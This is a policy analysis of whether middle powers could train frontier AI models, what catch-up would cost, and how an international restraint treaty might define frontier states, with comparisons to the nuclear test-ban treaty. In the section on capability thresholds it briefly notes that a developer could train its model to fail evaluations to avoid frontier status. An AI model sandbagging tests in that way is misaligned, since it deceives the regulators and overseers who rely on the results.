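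Computing power explains only part of the gap. Apertus used nearly twice as much as DeepSeek V3 and is a much weaker model. Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3's mixture-of-experts design uses only a fraction of its parameters. About 40% of the Swiss team's training data was in languages other than English, which does little to raise scores on most benchmarks, and the team excluded some text under its own rules. Researchers, courts and hospitals may still prefer a model whose training sources they can inspect.

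Switzerland can probably keep training models like Apertus, because it already has the Alps supercomputer and its universities have funding through 2028. It is very unlikely to train a frontier model by 2030, because Alps has less than 1% of the computing power that an average leading American developer may have had at the end of 2025.

### Where researchers train and work

People in the field often say AI talent is mobile and follows computing power and pay. The best-known data comes from MacroPolo's tracking of NeurIPS authors. Among the top fifth in 2022, 18% had a first degree from the United States, but 42% worked there. For China, the figures were 47% and 28%. Among the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States.

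American AI companies also hire researchers away from one another. In late 2024 OpenAI opened a laboratory in Zurich with three researchers from Google DeepMind's office there, and Meta hired all three in June 2025. Meta also hired Safe Superintelligence's first chief executive, Daniel Gross. That summer Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each.

But researchers have become less mobile. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the past year. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

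DeepSeek's staff had large clusters and good salaries at home, so their decision to stay fits the claim that computing power and pay attract researchers. Visa rules and politics may explain much of the American decline. Toronto and Zurich may keep more of their graduates if fewer people can move to California, though many will work there for Google, Meta or OpenAI. Some researchers leave rich companies to work on their own ideas, as Sutskever and LeCun did, but those two each raised a billion dollars or more to do it.

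Singapore had the second-highest concentration of AI talent in the world in 2025, at 1.82% of its LinkedIn members, according to Khaleej Times. Israel ranked first the previous year. These figures come from people's own profiles and include many who apply AI rather than develop it, so they are a poor measure of how many could run a large training job.

A frontier effort doesn't need many researchers, however. Motif built a good open model with fewer than 30 people, and the study of DeepSeek covered only about 200. Paying 200 researchers $5 million each would cost $1 billion a year, while the chips to match an average leading American developer would cost $25–30 billion. Spring Fu of MBZUAI considers people the harder constraint, and for Abu Dhabi she may be right. Canada and Switzerland already have enough good researchers for a team of 200, and a government that wanted more to return from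 abroad would first have to offer them chips.

Exceptional researchers could make up for a small budget if they found a method that needed far fewer chips. Larger developers would then try to copy the method or hire people who knew it, and could run it on far more chips. A small state would have to keep the method secret long enough to build a lead.

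## How fast a state could catch up, alone or jointly

No middle power has a frontier model today, but several could build one with enough money and time. A state has *latent capability* if it could build a frontier model within a known time of deciding to. Arms-control specialists use a similar idea, nuclear latency, for states that could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. The usual example is Japan, which keeps about nine tonnes of separated plutonium at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a weapon range from about six months to several years.

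The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the AI frontier keeps advancing. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a state with the material and the knowledge stays close to a weapon until it gives them up. But a state that trained a model equivalent to GPT-4 in 2026 would have a weaker model than several that anyone can download. Any estimate of catch-up time therefore depends on which frontier the state is trying to match. Matching the models that lead when a government decides to try may take a year or two, but matching those that lead when it finishes could take far longer, or never happen.

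Inspectors could also learn less about a state's plans from its AI chips than from its plutonium. A data center full of AI chips may be serving banks and hospitals, so counting the chips would show them how fast the state could train a model but not whether it intended to.

### How long one training run takes

In September 2025 the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and wants to repeat it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed:

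time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

Forty percent of peak speed is a little generous, since DeepSeek achieved about a third on V3. At that speed, the run would take 175 days.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. DeepSeek V3 fits that rate. It was at least as good as the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and took about a sixth of the compute Epoch estimates for GPT-4. A state that waited a year could do the Grok 4 job in 48 days at a threefold gain, or 24 days at a sixfold gain.

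Waiting helps less than this suggests, because the leaders use the same gains to do larger runs. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would occupy a million H100-equivalents for 145 days. If the leaders' runs grow 2.5 times a year, roughly as fast as chip sales, a state that stayed at 100,000 chips would need about a year to repeat a leader's run from 2026 and more than six years to repeat one from 2028.

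### What the calculation leaves out

The 145 days cover one run that works at the first attempt. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing OpenAI bought for research in 2024 went to experiments and to models it never released. If, for illustration, a national developer spent a fifth of its computing on the final run, the whole project would occupy the same 100,000 chips for about two years.

Equipment failures also slow training. Meta counted more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, and a cluster six times as large would have more. Reinforcement learning slows the schedule further because the model has to write long trial answers. Writing them is limited more by a chip's memory than by its arithmetic speed, so the chips run well below 40% of their peak.

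A state first needs chips, a site and a team. Current chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s draw about 100 megawatts. Noetra, a Japanese developer, expects to open its large cluster two years after the government chose the company, and the EU gives the winners of its gigafactory contest 18 months to open theirs.

The fastest newcomer so far is xAI. Elon Musk launched it in July 2023, and 19 months later, in February 2025, it released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time. It had American investors, early access to Nvidia's chips and experienced researchers from Google and OpenAI. It also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months by using an empty factory. But xAI didn't keep up for long. By June 2026 it was renting out its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *The Moonshot* (2026) by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment.

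A *crash program* is a state's emergency effort to reach the frontier as fast as possible, at high cost. No middle power has started one. Judging by xAI's pace, a rich state would probably need two to three years, if the United States let it buy the chips. France could move faster because Mistral already has a team. If Mistral is nine or ten months behind and improved at the leaders' recent pace, it would match the December 2026 frontier around autumn 2027, but the leaders would still be nine or ten months ahead.

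### What a pause would do to the target

An agreement to stop larger training runs would fix the level that other states have to reach. If research continued, efficiency gains would then bring that level within reach of more states every year. The table shows how long various machines would need to repeat the Grok 4 training run if they ran at 40% of peak speed and were used for nothing else.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | With 2025 methods | Two years later, at 3× a year | Two years later, at 6× a year |
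|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 7 years | 300 days | 74 days |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | 3.7 years | 149 days | 37 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 20 months | 67 days | 17 days |
| Mistral's site near Paris | 30,000 | 16 months | 54 days | 13 days |
| Large EU gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 145 days | 16 days | 4 days |

After two years at the slower rate, a Swiss university machine could do a run that required one of the best-funded American companies in 2025. If the leaders stopped at a run ten times larger, the same machines would take about two years longer to match it with threefold yearly gains, or a little over one year longer with sixfold gains.

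Mistral's progress suggests that even a sixfold yearly gain may be an underestimate. Large 4 seems about level with the best models of early 2026, so it has probably passed Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Mistral trained it with perhaps a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's compute. That implies a gain of roughly thirteenfold a year, though the figure relies on a rough estimate of Mistral's lag. If the frontier had frozen at Grok 4's level, Mistral might have caught up in little more than a year.

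However, Mistral had fifteen months of new research to learn from. The same might not happen during a pause if research also stopped. If only large training runs were capped, thousands of researchers would probably turn to improving small ones, and efficiency might grow faster than before. A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a cap, because an experiment on a few hundred chips looks like ordinary computing from outside.

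Efficiency gains could still slow down without such a ban. Researchers have to test many methods at full scale to know that they work, which was a problem for the BLOOM team because it had to rely on results from models a small fraction of the final size. The leaders could also stop publishing, and followers that caught up would have nobody ahead of them to copy. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes this point about China, arguing that its developers could not keep up without American help. On that account, followers would close the gap during a pause but make little progress beyond it.

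Two other premises are weaker. The target would rise gradually unless the agreement also covered improvements after the main training run, since developers can greatly improve a finished model with reinforcement learning and better software around it. States would also need chips to use the new methods. A pause might make chips cheaper by cutting the leaders' orders, but an agreement strict enough to stop large runs would probably track chip sales as well.

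Research would probably continue under any pause that governments could agree on soon, so the number of states with latent capability would grow within two or three years. Forethought calls a pause a stopgap because somebody will eventually build superintelligence anyway. Even a few years could still matter a great deal for safety research, but a fixed FLOP limit would allow more capable models every year as methods improved.

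### Shortcuts and their limits

A state can catch up fastest by downloading an open-weight model and training it further, as Yandex did. This skips the most expensive training run and immediately brings the state to about half a year behind the frontier. One such model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it larger than any model most middle powers have trained.

The supply of good open weights may not last. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that Meta's licence for Llama forbids most military uses. They also expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. A state that relied on open weights would then have to train its next model itself.

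Distillation would stop working if Washington again cut off foreign access to the best models. Leicht argues that followers would also lose sight of what those models can do, which would make them harder to imitate. Distillation therefore works best while access is open, which is when a state least needs its own model.

Renting chips saves the two years it takes to build a site. Leicht budgets $25 billion for rented chips and requisitioned public supercomputers to use before a joint developer's own data centers open. But the owner can end the contract, and so can the US government if the chips are American-owned. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting only as a way to start.

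A newcomer can learn unpublished methods by hiring researchers who have worked at a leading laboratory, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He thinks this opportunity is closing, because the laboratories now let fewer employees see a whole project. They also rely more on AI agents that write and run code, and a newcomer without a good model of its own would have to buy those agents from American companies. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival language models, according to Leicht.

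### The Oxford Martin blueprint

The shortcuts don't solve the problem of scale, so some researchers want middle powers to build one developer together. Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the best-known plan, a blueprint that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. They think a partnership of "AI bridge powers", their term for middle powers with real AI abilities, could produce frontier models.

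Their economic case starts from the fact that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's website that summarizes the plan, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and each pay for its own use.

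Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and the largest cluster $20.6 billion, up from about $3 billion. A dozen rich countries could afford one run and one cluster, but Abecassis and colleagues warn that leading developers may need several of each in a year.

The chips will probably arrive later than the plan assumed. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters, against 231,000 in China and about 1.1 million in the United States. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take all 79,000 six months, and they are spread across six countries. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. The planned sites will probably open at least a year later, with less than half as many chips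 each.

Some of the training could run across several sites. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on methods that let computing centers in different countries train a shared model without handing over their data. But the links between distant sites are slow, and according to the blueprint, a few large clusters would still perform better.

The plan's most quoted figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers work in, or originally came from, countries other than the United States and China. According to the plan's notes, its team took the top 100 people on Google Scholar who label their field "machine learning". Origin alone is enough to be counted among the 87, so the figure includes an Indian-born professor who has spent thirty years in California, and would include a Russian or an Iranian.

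So the figure measures how many famous researchers have some tie to the rest of the world, not how many would move. It is also a poor measure of skill in training large models, because citations build up over decades and favor university research. Many of the engineers who ran the largest recent training runs have published little, since their employers keep the methods secret. Abecassis and colleagues are probably right that good pay, many chips and a public purpose would attract some people home, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

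### What a serious attempt would cost

In June 2026, days after Washington's order shut down Fable, Leicht estimated the cost of a joint developer. He says he isn't an expert on chips or data centers and claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude.

| Item, over four years | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in secure data centers | $275–300 billion |
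| Payments and subsidies to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Pay for about 3,000 staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the middle powers' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid connections | $13 billion |
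| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to about $500 billion. The largest looks high, since the 5 to 6 gigawatts Leicht expects would cost $150–180 billion at Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt. He adds a premium because the project would have little experience and would be buying in a crowded market.

His number of chips may be too low, however. Three million B200s equal about 6.9 million H100s, five times the upper estimate of what an average leading American developer had at the end of 2025. If the leaders' stocks of chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each of them will pass that level around the end of 2027. The project would then need more money unless that growth slowed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would also add about $100 billion to the cost.

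Spending $500 billion over four years would take about half a percent of the combined yearly economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the partners Leicht thinks might actually join. Germany alone has taken on similar debt packages. But five American technology companies were on course to spend more than $500 billion in 2026 alone, and Brookings concludes that no coalition could come close to matching them. Leicht thinks this comparison is misleading because most of the companies' chips serve paying customers, and a new developer would have few of them. He is right about the first years, but later the project would need customers to pay for the next generation, and its members might have to push their own companies to buy from it.

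The two plans differ on the value of partial success. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", since a partnership that missed the frontier would still train people, collect good data and build infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project too small to reach the frontier would not address the danger that justified it. Europe's record partly supports him, because governments there tend to approve ambitious projects and then cut their budgets. A joint developer with $50 billion would be much like Mistral, but with more bureaucracy.

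### Speed and governance

Leicht expects a rough first model, a few months behind the frontier, soon after the first clusters open, and a frontier model about two years after launch if things go well. No large project between governments has moved that fast. CERN, the European physics laboratory, opened its first accelerator, a small one, three years after its founding treaty took effect. Airbus took more than thirty years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. The partners in ITER, the fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect to start research in 2034. Abecassis and colleagues cite all three and want a faster structure, in which appointed managers run the project and member states only supervise them.

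Leicht's design goes further in that direction. The developer would resemble a private AI company and be run by a small group of founders. Each government would appoint a senior official, a "project czar", to deal with it. Members would make commitments of most of their money and sites in advance that were hard to reverse, because Washington would try to buy them off one by one. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, since all three depend on American security guarantees. Without them, the project would lack Google DeepMind's home country (Britain), the main suppliers of photoresist (Japan) and the makers of most advanced memory (South Korea).

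The partners would also need American chips for the whole four years. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in which, if Washington blocked the chips, the members would withhold chipmaking machines and other supplies, and Nvidia, which would lose sales and parts, would lobby for the project. This assumes that American officials would not take the project seriously enough to risk their own supply, so the shield would weaken as the project improved. Nvidia's influence in Washington may also have shrunk since Jensen Huang resigned.

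*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an analysis of how states would act without coordination, assumes that the best AI will also produce the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's advantage could only grow. If that is right, the gap would keep widening during a two-year project to catch up, and faster as AI came closer to doing research by itself, so a state that started late would not catch up. The assumption may be wrong if chips or experiments limit the pace of research more than ideas do.

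Governments have shown little interest in any of this. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together. Nine months later the response was patchy, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*, because of differences between those countries. Brazil and India, for example, don't share Canada's regret at the passing of the old order. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister has called for coalitions to build AI as well as govern it. So far the larger joint initiative has been a statement in which 20 countries and the EU asked for controls on frontier models.

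### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether a joint developer is worth $500 billion depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, based on whether frontier progress is fast or slow and whether the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, is large or small. In the scenario they call Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Leading companies block distillation and keep their methods secret, Washington restricts the best systems, and allies compete for places on an access list.

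The other three, judging by their names, combine a large premium with slow progress (Tiered Access), a small premium with fast progress (Transform or Die), and a small premium with slow progress (Adopt for Advantage). If the premium is small, a state can run an open model and spend its money on using it well, so a national developer adds little. A joint developer looks both useful and feasible only if the premium is large and progress is slow, because the frontier would barely move during the two or three years of construction.

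Abecassis and colleagues think that clever design can make up for fewer chips, citing DeepSeek and Mistral as proof. But if clever design is enough, rivals will copy it, the premium will stay small, and the case for a public developer will weaken. Their blueprint works best if the partnership discovers something important and keeps it secret, which is hard for an organization with many member governments.

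Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise governments to look for measures that help in several scenarios, and they consider a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in almost all of them. They also recommend keeping options open. A modest national team may be one way to do that, since it would shorten a crash program.

### What Leicht recommends

Readers disagree about where Leicht stands. In February 2026, he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, published *The Race Worth Winning* with the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) and the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They argued that middle powers were never going to win the race to build models and should compete on using imported ones. They listed waiting for a sovereign solution as one way to fail.

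*The Moonshot* at first seems to give the opposite advice. 80,000 Hours introduces Leicht as someone who thinks middle powers should build their own frontier models together, though its summary of the same interview says he prefers to tie allied industries into the American supply chain. In *The Future’s Not Set*, the blogger guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing. The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks a newer post by Leicht, *Alliance Engine*, in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She says he now sees some merit in Europe's plans for industrial AI but wants to build them on American frontier models, which she thinks would invite further capture by American firms.

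These accounts are more consistent than they seem. Leicht argued in June that if frontier AI becomes decisive and the United States can't be relied on, middle powers can protect themselves only with a frontier model of their own. But he also wrote that no government would pay for one, and he went back to recommending access deals, data centers and trade. His newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, shows his doubts about relying on the United States growing over the spring. A February post explained how to import frontier AI, and a May post, written before the June order, predicted that access would soon be scarce and selective.

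Leicht's argument that a model some months behind the frontier is useless if access closes and unnecessary if it stays open overlooks temporary restrictions like that of June 2026, which still did harm. A hospital or tax office that could have switched to a domestic model ten months behind the frontier would have kept working until Washington reversed its decision, and that protection costs far less than $500 billion. It would not be enough against a lasting cut-off, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski combine open-weight reserves with negotiated guarantees of access and some regional pooling of computing power.

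## How an agreement could define a frontier state

Treaty lawyers would have to decide how close to the frontier a state's developers must be for it to count as a frontier state. They would also have to decide which state a model belongs to when its researchers work in London, its owner is in California and its chips are in Abu Dhabi. These decisions could determine which states must ratify an agreement before it takes effect, which states' data centers inspectors visit first and which states sit on the governing council.

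### Five possible tests

Negotiators could use any of these tests or combine several:

- Training test: a developer headquartered in the state has trained a model with more than a set number of FLOP.
- Capability test: a model from such a developer has scored above a set level in trials that an agreed body ran.
- Location test: data centers in the state hold more than a set number of H100-equivalents, whoever owns the chips.
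- Ownership test: companies headquartered in the state own more than a set number of H100-equivalents, wherever the chips are.
- List: the agreement names the state.

Researchers already use the training test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted a place as a middle power if, by published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a model at California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. France and Canada were boundary cases, because Mistral and Cohere train large models that fall below the threshold. The test suited the paper's purpose of finding governments that can't regulate a model at the point where its abilities are set.

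### Thresholds in laws and draft treaties

Existing laws use training-compute thresholds to identify the largest AI models and place extra duties on their developers, not to classify states. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes duties related to catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents.

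Training compute is a proxy for what lawmakers care about, which is what a model can do. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that officials often learn a model's abilities only after the developer has trained or even released it, when a thief could already have copied it. But a developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before starting. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard that governments meant to raise over time so that it would always cover only a few systems. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used that figure, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

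The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, proposes much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. MIRI's team chose low limits because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Some models close to the 2025 frontier were still only slightly above the proposed ban threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

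| Threshold | Source | Effect | Middle powers with a model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California | Duties on catastrophic risk and incidents | None known |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | France, perhaps |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI proposal | Ban | France, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the UAE and perhaps others |
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI proposal | Approval and monitoring | Also South Korea, India, Israel and others |

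The last column uses the standard formula for training compute, which leaves out any training after the initial run. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, Switzerland would count as a frontier state because its universities built Apertus. A test of who leads in AI shouldn't give that result, but the MIRI limits apply to every member alike, so they don't depend on identifying the leaders.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fills in details that any FLOP test would need. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. It also addresses a possible dispute over counting. A developer might claim that each 8-bit operation counts as half, because a chip can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Under the draft, inspectors would use the higher count.

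### Five hard cases

The table below applies the tests with thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and a lag of at most one year on Epoch AI's capability index. Both chip tests use 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 145 days. A list has no threshold, so the last column is a guess at which states negotiators would list.

| | Training | Capability | Location | Ownership | List |
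|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only if Gemini counts as British | Only if Gemini counts as British | Probably, if Nvidia's partners installed what they promised | Unclear, depends on cloud companies such as Nscale | Probably |
| UAE | No | No | Yes, once Stargate UAE's first stage opens | Probably soon | Probably |
| Israel | No published run | No model to test | Probably not | Only if Safe Superintelligence buys chips and counts as Israeli | Possibly |
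| Malaysia | No | No | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Taiwan | No | No | Probably not, if only installed chips count | Probably not | China would object |

Britain's status depends on whether "headquartered" refers to Google DeepMind or to its American parent. Schwab and colleagues class Britain as a middle power, which fits the British government's limited control over Gemini. Defining frontier states by where the ultimate parent company is headquartered would avoid the ambiguity, but Britain would then have no special duty to monitor Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

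In the UAE, the two chip tests could give opposite results. If G42 becomes an American company, as Emirati officials have suggested, its chips in Abu Dhabi will count toward the American total under the ownership test but the Emirati total under the location test.

The first two tests fail for secretive companies such as Safe Superintelligence, because they can't be applied to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The ownership test could apply once the company spends Nvidia's money on chips, but those chips would probably count toward the United States.

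Malaysia qualifies only by location, since foreign companies rent much of the computing power in its data centers. The location test therefore identifies states that host computing power, not necessarily those that can build a model. It is also hard for outsiders to apply. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that public sources rarely list all private clusters or show how heavily their owners use them.

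Taiwan has the opposite problem, because firms there package nearly all the world's advanced AI chips. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, chipmakers sold 9 million H100-equivalents in the year before January 2026, about 60% of the world stock at that date. They would sell over 400,000 a week in 2026. A few days' output waiting in warehouses would therefore make Taiwan a frontier state unless the test counted only installed chips. With that correction, none of the tests would cover Taiwan, even though every frontier developer depends on it, so an agreement would need a separate rule for chip factories.

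### Why thresholds go out of date

Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute doesn't stop progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. One threshold therefore can't both restrain training and identify frontier states for long. If efficiency triples each year, drafters would have to cut a 10²⁶ limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep catching models of the same ability. If the leaders' training runs also grow 2.5-fold a year, drafters would have to raise the limit to about 6.3 × 10²⁶ over the same period to keep picking out only the leaders, which is 56 times the lower figure.

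A FLOP count also misses part of what makes a model capable. When a developer distills a stronger model or starts from open weights, as Yandex did, the compute that went into the original doesn't appear in the developer's total. Drafters would also have to specify whether the trial answers a model generates during reinforcement learning count as training. Better software around a finished model changes none of its parameters, so it isn't training. Belfield adds that progress in spreading a training run across many small sites would weaken the approach.

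The capability test avoids these problems, but it requires access to the model. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Testers would also need the model's safeguards switched off, because otherwise a refusal would count as a failure. Tests also stop being useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did, and a developer that wanted to avoid frontier status could train its model to fail.

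A threshold set as a number of chips goes out of date more predictably. In January 2026, 100,000 H100-equivalents made up 0.7% of the world's stock, and at the recent growth rate they would make up about 0.1% two years later. Drafters could instead set the threshold as a share of the world's stock, but they would need a much better count of that stock than exists today.

Somebody therefore has to be able to change the thresholds quickly. Finke suggests a four-month notice period for leaving an agreement, because the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. Revising a threshold every few years would be much too slow by that standard. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the head of a new agency could change a FLOP limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. That is fast enough,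 but many governments would hesitate to give one official so much power.

### The test-ban treaty's list of 44

Naming the frontier states in a list seems to avoid the need for measurement, but an agreement could stall if every listed state had to ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes legal effect only when all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

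Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to take effect only after every state able to test a nuclear weapon had joined, meaning the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Nobody wanted to name only those eight, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), so negotiators looked for neutral criteria that would include them. One draft listed states that hosted important monitoring stations, and India withdrew its stations.

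The final list consists of states that took part in the 1996 Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear reactors. India could hardly avoid being listed by giving up its reactors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains that the cut-off date for membership of the conference was 18 June, a day after the conference decided to admit Israel and others. The criteria also brought in states with no weapons program, such as Bangladesh, which complained that it was too poor to ratify without first checking its budget.

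Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, had proposed that if the listed states hadn't all ratified after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough to bring the treaty into force, subject to a conference that any of those states could request. Russia and Britain rejected it. India then blocked the treaty in the conference, partly because it considered the list an attack on its sovereignty, and Australia had to take the text to the UN General Assembly.

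By September 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications but still lacked nine of the 44, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The speaker of its parliament justified this by pointing to America's failure to ratify.

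The delay in bringing the test-ban treaty into force has practical consequences. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. *Nuclear Testing* (2026), a collection of documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, includes the reply of Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organization. He said its sensors had recorded two tremors too weak for anyone to identify the cause with confidence. If the treaty were in force, a member could have asked for inspectors, who would have had to arrive within six days.

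The treaty makes its list very hard to fix, because members can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force, which can't happen until every state on the list ratifies it.

The test-ban treaty has been of some use. Governments have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But sensors can detect most nuclear explosions from abroad, while a large training run looks like any other heavy use of a data center. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on inspections, and the test-ban treaty's inspections have never started.

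A shorter list of only the eight would have left out North Korea, which has since tested nuclear weapons six times. A list for AI could become outdated faster. In September 2023, when Falcon 180B came out, negotiators might well have named the UAE, whose models have since fallen far behind. If an agreement needs a list, it should name only the few states whose absence would make the agreement pointless, and let the others waive a missing ratification after a fixed time.

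### Should frontier status bring privileges?

Frontier status could bring a permanent seat on the governing council or better access to chips. In the nuclear test-ban talks, the nuclear powers wanted guaranteed council seats, while Japan and many developing countries opposed any permanent seats.

Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China, then add states with significant power or leverage over AI. They argue that power over the agreement should match power in the world, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft instead gives fixed seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Russia would therefore have seats, while Japan, South Korea and the UAE would have to win election.

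Awarding permanent seats based on capability would encourage states to race, and a test based on training compute would be easy to pass. Mistral's site near Paris could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. If a training run of that size earned a permanent seat, France could get one by training an oversized, wasteful model. Several other governments could do the same within a few years, while the agreement was supposed to be discouraging large runs.

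Negotiators could remove that incentive by setting a cutoff date in the past. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so India did not gain that status by testing one in 1974. But a past date still rewards the states that raced earliest, and India has never accepted the result.

An agreement could instead reward states for joining, regardless of what AI they can build. Belfield would let governments import the best AI chips only if they accepted inspections and regulated their developers. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, only members could own or operate AI chips on any scale. A state without a frontier developer would gain as much from signing as a state with one, so it would have no reason to create one before joining.

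The United States and China would still want more influence than other members, because they would be giving up the most. Giving those two extra votes may be acceptable, provided no other state can earn the same votes by training a bigger model. If frontier status brought only burdens, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to hide its results, as Safe Superintelligence already does for commercial reasons. It would therefore be better to base inspection duties on chips, which are harder to hide, and apply them to every member.

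## Which states an AI restraint agreement must include

A *restraint agreement* is an international agreement to pause, slow or cap the development of frontier AI. Any state outside it could continue development, but every state that must ratify it could delay the agreement, as nine states have done with the test-ban treaty. Negotiators therefore need the shortest list of members that would still make the agreement work. The table lists the verdicts on states other than the United States and China.

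| State | Best domestic model | Who could stop a national effort | Frontier model by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4, nine or ten months behind the frontier | United States, by withholding chips | Unlikely |
| South Korea | Somewhat behind Mistral's | United States, at some risk to its memory supply | Unlikely |
| United Kingdom | Far weaker than Google's Gemini | United States, or Alphabet by moving DeepMind's work | Very unlikely |
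| UAE | Well behind Mistral's | United States, by taking G42 off a list | Very unlikely |
| Saudi Arabia | An Arabic specialist | United States, by refusing licences | Very unlikely |
| Japan | Behind Mistral's, probably behind South Korea's | United States, at some risk to its chip materials | Very unlikely |
| India | Well behind Mistral's | United States, by limiting chip sales | Very unlikely |
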